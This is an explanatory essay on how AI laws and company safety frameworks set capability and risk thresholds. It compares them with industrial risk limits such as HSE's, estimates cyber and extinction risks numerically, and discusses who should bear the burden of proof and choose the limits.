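Rules for the most capable AI models mostly set thresholds for the severity of a harm or for a model's abilities. They rarely set a maximum acceptable probability of harm. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from their models "would be deemed intolerable". They could define those thresholds by a model's abilities or by estimates of risk, and they have mostly chosen abilities.

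### What laws and companies use now

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards to a model or withhold it. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" for biological risk if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability and severity of harm. A model can be very capable and still pose little risk if hardly anyone with bad intentions can use it.

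Companies' capability thresholds also differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models from April 2026 that evaluators tested on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated it High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic had dropped that category from its policy in February.

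California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by its severity. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and in California it must come from a single incident. HSE's criterion for chemical sites covers accidents with almost the same number of deaths, but it also sets a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, which the American definitions do not. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it, but not for choosing a weak one.

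The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to a test of acceptable risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a developer compares its estimate of each risk with acceptance criteria and leaves a safety margin for errors and later improvements in the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, halt deployment or withdraw the model. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate", and the code sets no numerical limit of its own.

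*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for numerical limits in 12 companies' frameworks. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance. A few gave numbers for severity but no probability they would accept. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

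The frameworks scored between 8 and 34 percent overall. Those scores are less informative than the missing numbers, because the reviewers work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and marked the companies against SaferAI's own model of good practice. They also judged the companies by their documents, and a company may do more than it writes down.

### Proposals to let governments intervene

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government power to stop or discourage companies from releasing a model with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles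 for AI legislation and argued that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or legally required, to hold back a model that looks dangerous.

These were still proposals at the start of December. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably to an earlier version in September, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

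### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for numerical limits on AI risk. One such limit might be that a model must not raise the yearly probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a stated number of percentage points. The developer would then analyse how the model's abilities could lead to that harm, work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and set its capability threshold there.

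Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for companies to start by setting a limit on risk. A company that chooses its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also use the same limit for different dangers, whereas separately chosen capability thresholds may tolerate far more risk from one danger than from another. But Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. Crossing a risk threshold could also oblige a company to run more tests or notify a regulator.

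*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes expressing the risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, then matching each level of AI ability with the level of protection needed to stay within that tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is one expected death a year, and a model with a certain test score would cause 20 expected deaths a year without safeguards. The safeguards must then prevent 95 percent of the harm. If the next model would cause 100 without safeguards, they must prevent 99 percent.

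One sample tolerance, meant only as an illustration, allows up to a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At the 10 percent limit, such damage would occur about once a decade on average.

Many companies instead judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes competitors' models, it moves. Suppose each new model may be 10 percent riskier than the last one on the market. After ten releases the risk is

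1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times its original level, although every release passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can grow unnoticed in this way.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate the harm behind the companies' thresholds. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts *N*, the probability of success *P* and the harm per success *h*:

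expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*.

They then subtract the harm expected without AI. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $50,000, for a total of $10 million. If AI raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, the total becomes $18 million, so AI adds $8 million.

A model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone could use through a public interface is estimated to cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year. To get below the $1 billion level in the California law, a developer would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5 percent of what public access would allow.

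The total is much less certain than it looks. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves and left out AI's help to defenders. The comparison with the law is also inexact, because the $68 billion comes mostly from many small frauds, while the law concerns a single incident. The researchers base their proposed trigger for extra safeguards on capability rather than the dollar figure. The safeguards would start once a model could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate reliably above zero.

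For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support even a rough number. Sophisticated attacks have been too rare to show how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate each of these figures, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks.

The probability of success is also a product of several steps, and AI may help with some much more than others. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack properly and a 1 percent chance at each of two practical stages. The overall chance is

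0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 / 20,000.

A model that makes the planning certain to succeed only doubles the overall chance of success, while one that raises the chance of success at both practical stages to 10 percent makes it 100 times higher. AI companies' tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, on which models already score very well, and measure the practical stages much less. The researchers found no test that covered the whole process, that outsiders could repeat and that models had not already mastered. They also warn that laboratory automation and biological design software are weakening the practical barriers.

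Their threshold for automated AI research would apply when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The threshold includes no estimate of harm, so the method produces no probability for the outcome that worries people most, a loss of control that kills everyone.

### The numerical comparison

Suppose someone puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years at 10 percent. Spread evenly, that is

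1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1 percent a year.

Extinction would kill everyone, so its estimated probability is also each person's individual risk of dying from it. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators limit individual risk to one in a million a year. The extinction estimate is about 10,000 times higher, or roughly 1% a year.

The British criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people gives a far lower limit. If the permitted frequency keeps falling in proportion to the number of deaths, a slope of −1 on a frequency-number curve, the limit for 8.2 billion deaths is

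(1 / 5,000) × (50 / 8,200,000,000) ≈ 1 / 820,000,000,000 a year,

or roughly 1 in a trillion. The table also includes Kosonen's "very conservative" figure for AI, a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe in a century, treated here as a risk of extinction. It comes to about 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Yearly limit | 10 percent in a decade | 1 in 1,000 in a century |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers: 1 in 1,000 | 10 times the limit | A hundredth of it |
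| HSE, public: 1 in 10,000 | 100 times | A tenth of it |
| HSE, broadly acceptable: 1 in a million | 10,000 times | 10 times |
| British 50-death criterion, extended: about 1 in a trillion | 8 billion times | 8 million times |

The last row is doubtful. HSE warned that its criterion might not suit even a burst dam, and extending it to the whole world multiplies the number of deaths by more than 100 million. The result also depends on the slope. The Dutch guideline, which has a slope of −2, would give a limit about 80 billion times lower. Regulators disagree widely even about much smaller accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

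No company could show that it had met a limit of 1 in a trillion, since any safety argument might contain a mistake. But the calculation counts only people alive now, so anyone who cares about future generations would want a lower limit.

The first three rows need no such extension because they concern only the risk to each person. A 10 percent risk of extinction in a decade exceeds even the limit for workers in dangerous trades. It would meet HSE's limit for the public only if the estimate were about 100 times too high.

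### Are the estimates good enough to compare?

For people who accept estimates like these, the philosophical dispute about tiny probabilities hardly matters, because even someone who ignored every risk below one in a million a year would have to consider both columns of the table. The dispute does matter for smaller decisions. A company might argue that releasing one more model adds almost nothing to the danger, much as one donor has almost no effect on it.

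Critics reply that the estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction is an opinion, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that research on catastrophic AI risk has produced increasingly detailed scenarios but few ways to assign them probabilities. Dividing such an estimate by a risk limit borrowed from chemical plants gives a ratio that looks precise but is no more reliable than the estimate.

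*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD blog post, describes discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit among AI companies, officials and experts from the nuclear and aviation industries. Under the heading "Beware the analogy", it reports that participants cautioned against comparing AI with such industries because AI models keep changing, have little history of accidents and can be used for almost anything. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

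That answer is only partly convincing. Reactors were new, but engineers could list their pumps, valves and pipes and estimate how often each would fail. American regulators published their first large study of this kind in 1975, and the NRC set its safety goals 11 years later. Jackson and colleagues explain that these methods assume people can identify most of the ways a system could fail in advance, which is much harder with a general-purpose AI model. Aviation regulators had even more evidence, since they derived the one-in-a-billion target from an accident record.

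HSE's limit for the public is a reasonable starting point for AI, because the risk of death that people should have to bear does not depend on whether the danger comes from a reactor or a computer, unless the benefits differ. But how well anyone can estimate the risk depends a great deal on the technology, so it is much less reasonable to treat a researcher's guess about AI as if it were a reactor's failure rate.

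Doubt about the estimates does not make the risk small, however. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 99 percent chance that AI poses no risk of extinction and a 1 percent chance that the pessimists are right. The sceptic's own probability is

0.01 × 10 percent = 0.1 percent in a decade,

or about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is exactly HSE's limit for the public. To get down to one in a million a year, the sceptic would have to be 99.99 percent sure that the pessimists are wrong. Few people can justify that much confidence about a technology this new.

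Amodei's November essay objects to such numbers for a different reason. It argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models. The risk from reactors also depends on how careful people are, and a limit is useful precisely because people can change the risk.

Other industries also have rules that do not require estimating a probability, such as the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that all five industries they studied combine such rules with probability estimates, and they recommend the same for AI. These rules are difficult to apply to AI because developers do not design a model part by part and cannot fully explain how it works, so they have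 few ways to guarantee that it will never do a particular thing.

### Who has to prove what?

When evidence is poor, whoever has to prove the case will often lose. Aircraft manufacturers must show that a design is safe before it carries passengers. In the Benzene case, by contrast, the Supreme Court required OSHA to show a significant risk before it could regulate. If the limit for an AI model were a one-in-a-million risk of causing extinction per year, developers could probably release nothing if they had to prove that a model's risk was below the limit, and the government could probably block nothing if it had to prove that the risk was above it.

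The wording of a law can matter more than its numerical risk threshold. Anthropic's June proposal would apply to models that pose a "significant" risk, the same word a court relied on when it ruled against OSHA. Unless Congress said otherwise, a court might again require the government to prove that a risk is significant before regulating it.

Deadlines matter too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that would require a federal agency to evaluate each leading model before release. The agency could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was late, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default.

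Some companies have accepted part of the burden of proof. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biological risk, but treated the model as if it did. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. This is a sensible way to handle doubt when it leads to extra safeguards, but it would have much greater downsides if it led to a ban.

### Who should choose the number?

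Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set the limits, because companies profit from a risk that falls mostly on other people. Campos and colleagues agree, and point out that in aviation the FAA, not the manufacturers, decides how often a catastrophic failure may occur. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei was proposing rules while Anthropic led the commercial race.

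The main difficulty is a lack of information. Amodei argued in June that regulators often know too little to make complicated economic trade-offs, and that an AI law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed costs without reducing danger. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits they have already set. Developers would still have a reason to produce low estimates, so the arrangement depends heavily on the auditors. Choosing a limit takes less technical knowledge than estimating the risk, and regulators could begin choosing one before the estimates are reliable. Koessler and colleagues argue for starting early, since people will need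 time to agree on how much risk to accept.

### The benefits forgone

HSE normally forbids a risk in its top band whatever the benefits, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a regulator should consider benefits when deciding where that band begins. They think AI may have no close counterpart in other industries, so copying another industry's limit could be a mistake. Maritime regulators measured benefits by company revenue. For AI, that measure would miss much of the value of a new cure or scientific discovery.

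A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction means

0.01 × 8,200,000,000 = 82 million

expected deaths a year. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so even an AI that prevented every one of those deaths would not make up for that risk within the same year. Its benefits could last for centuries, though, while the danger might pass once people learned to control the technology. The more useful comparison is therefore between building AI now and building it later.

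Suppose a year's delay, used for safety work, would cut the total risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent. The delay would save 82 million expected lives, more than even perfect medicine could save in a year. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, cutting it by a tenth would save 820,000 expected lives, and a year of faster medical progress might well be worth more than that. Both risks are far too large to ignore, but they could justify opposite decisions about the delay.
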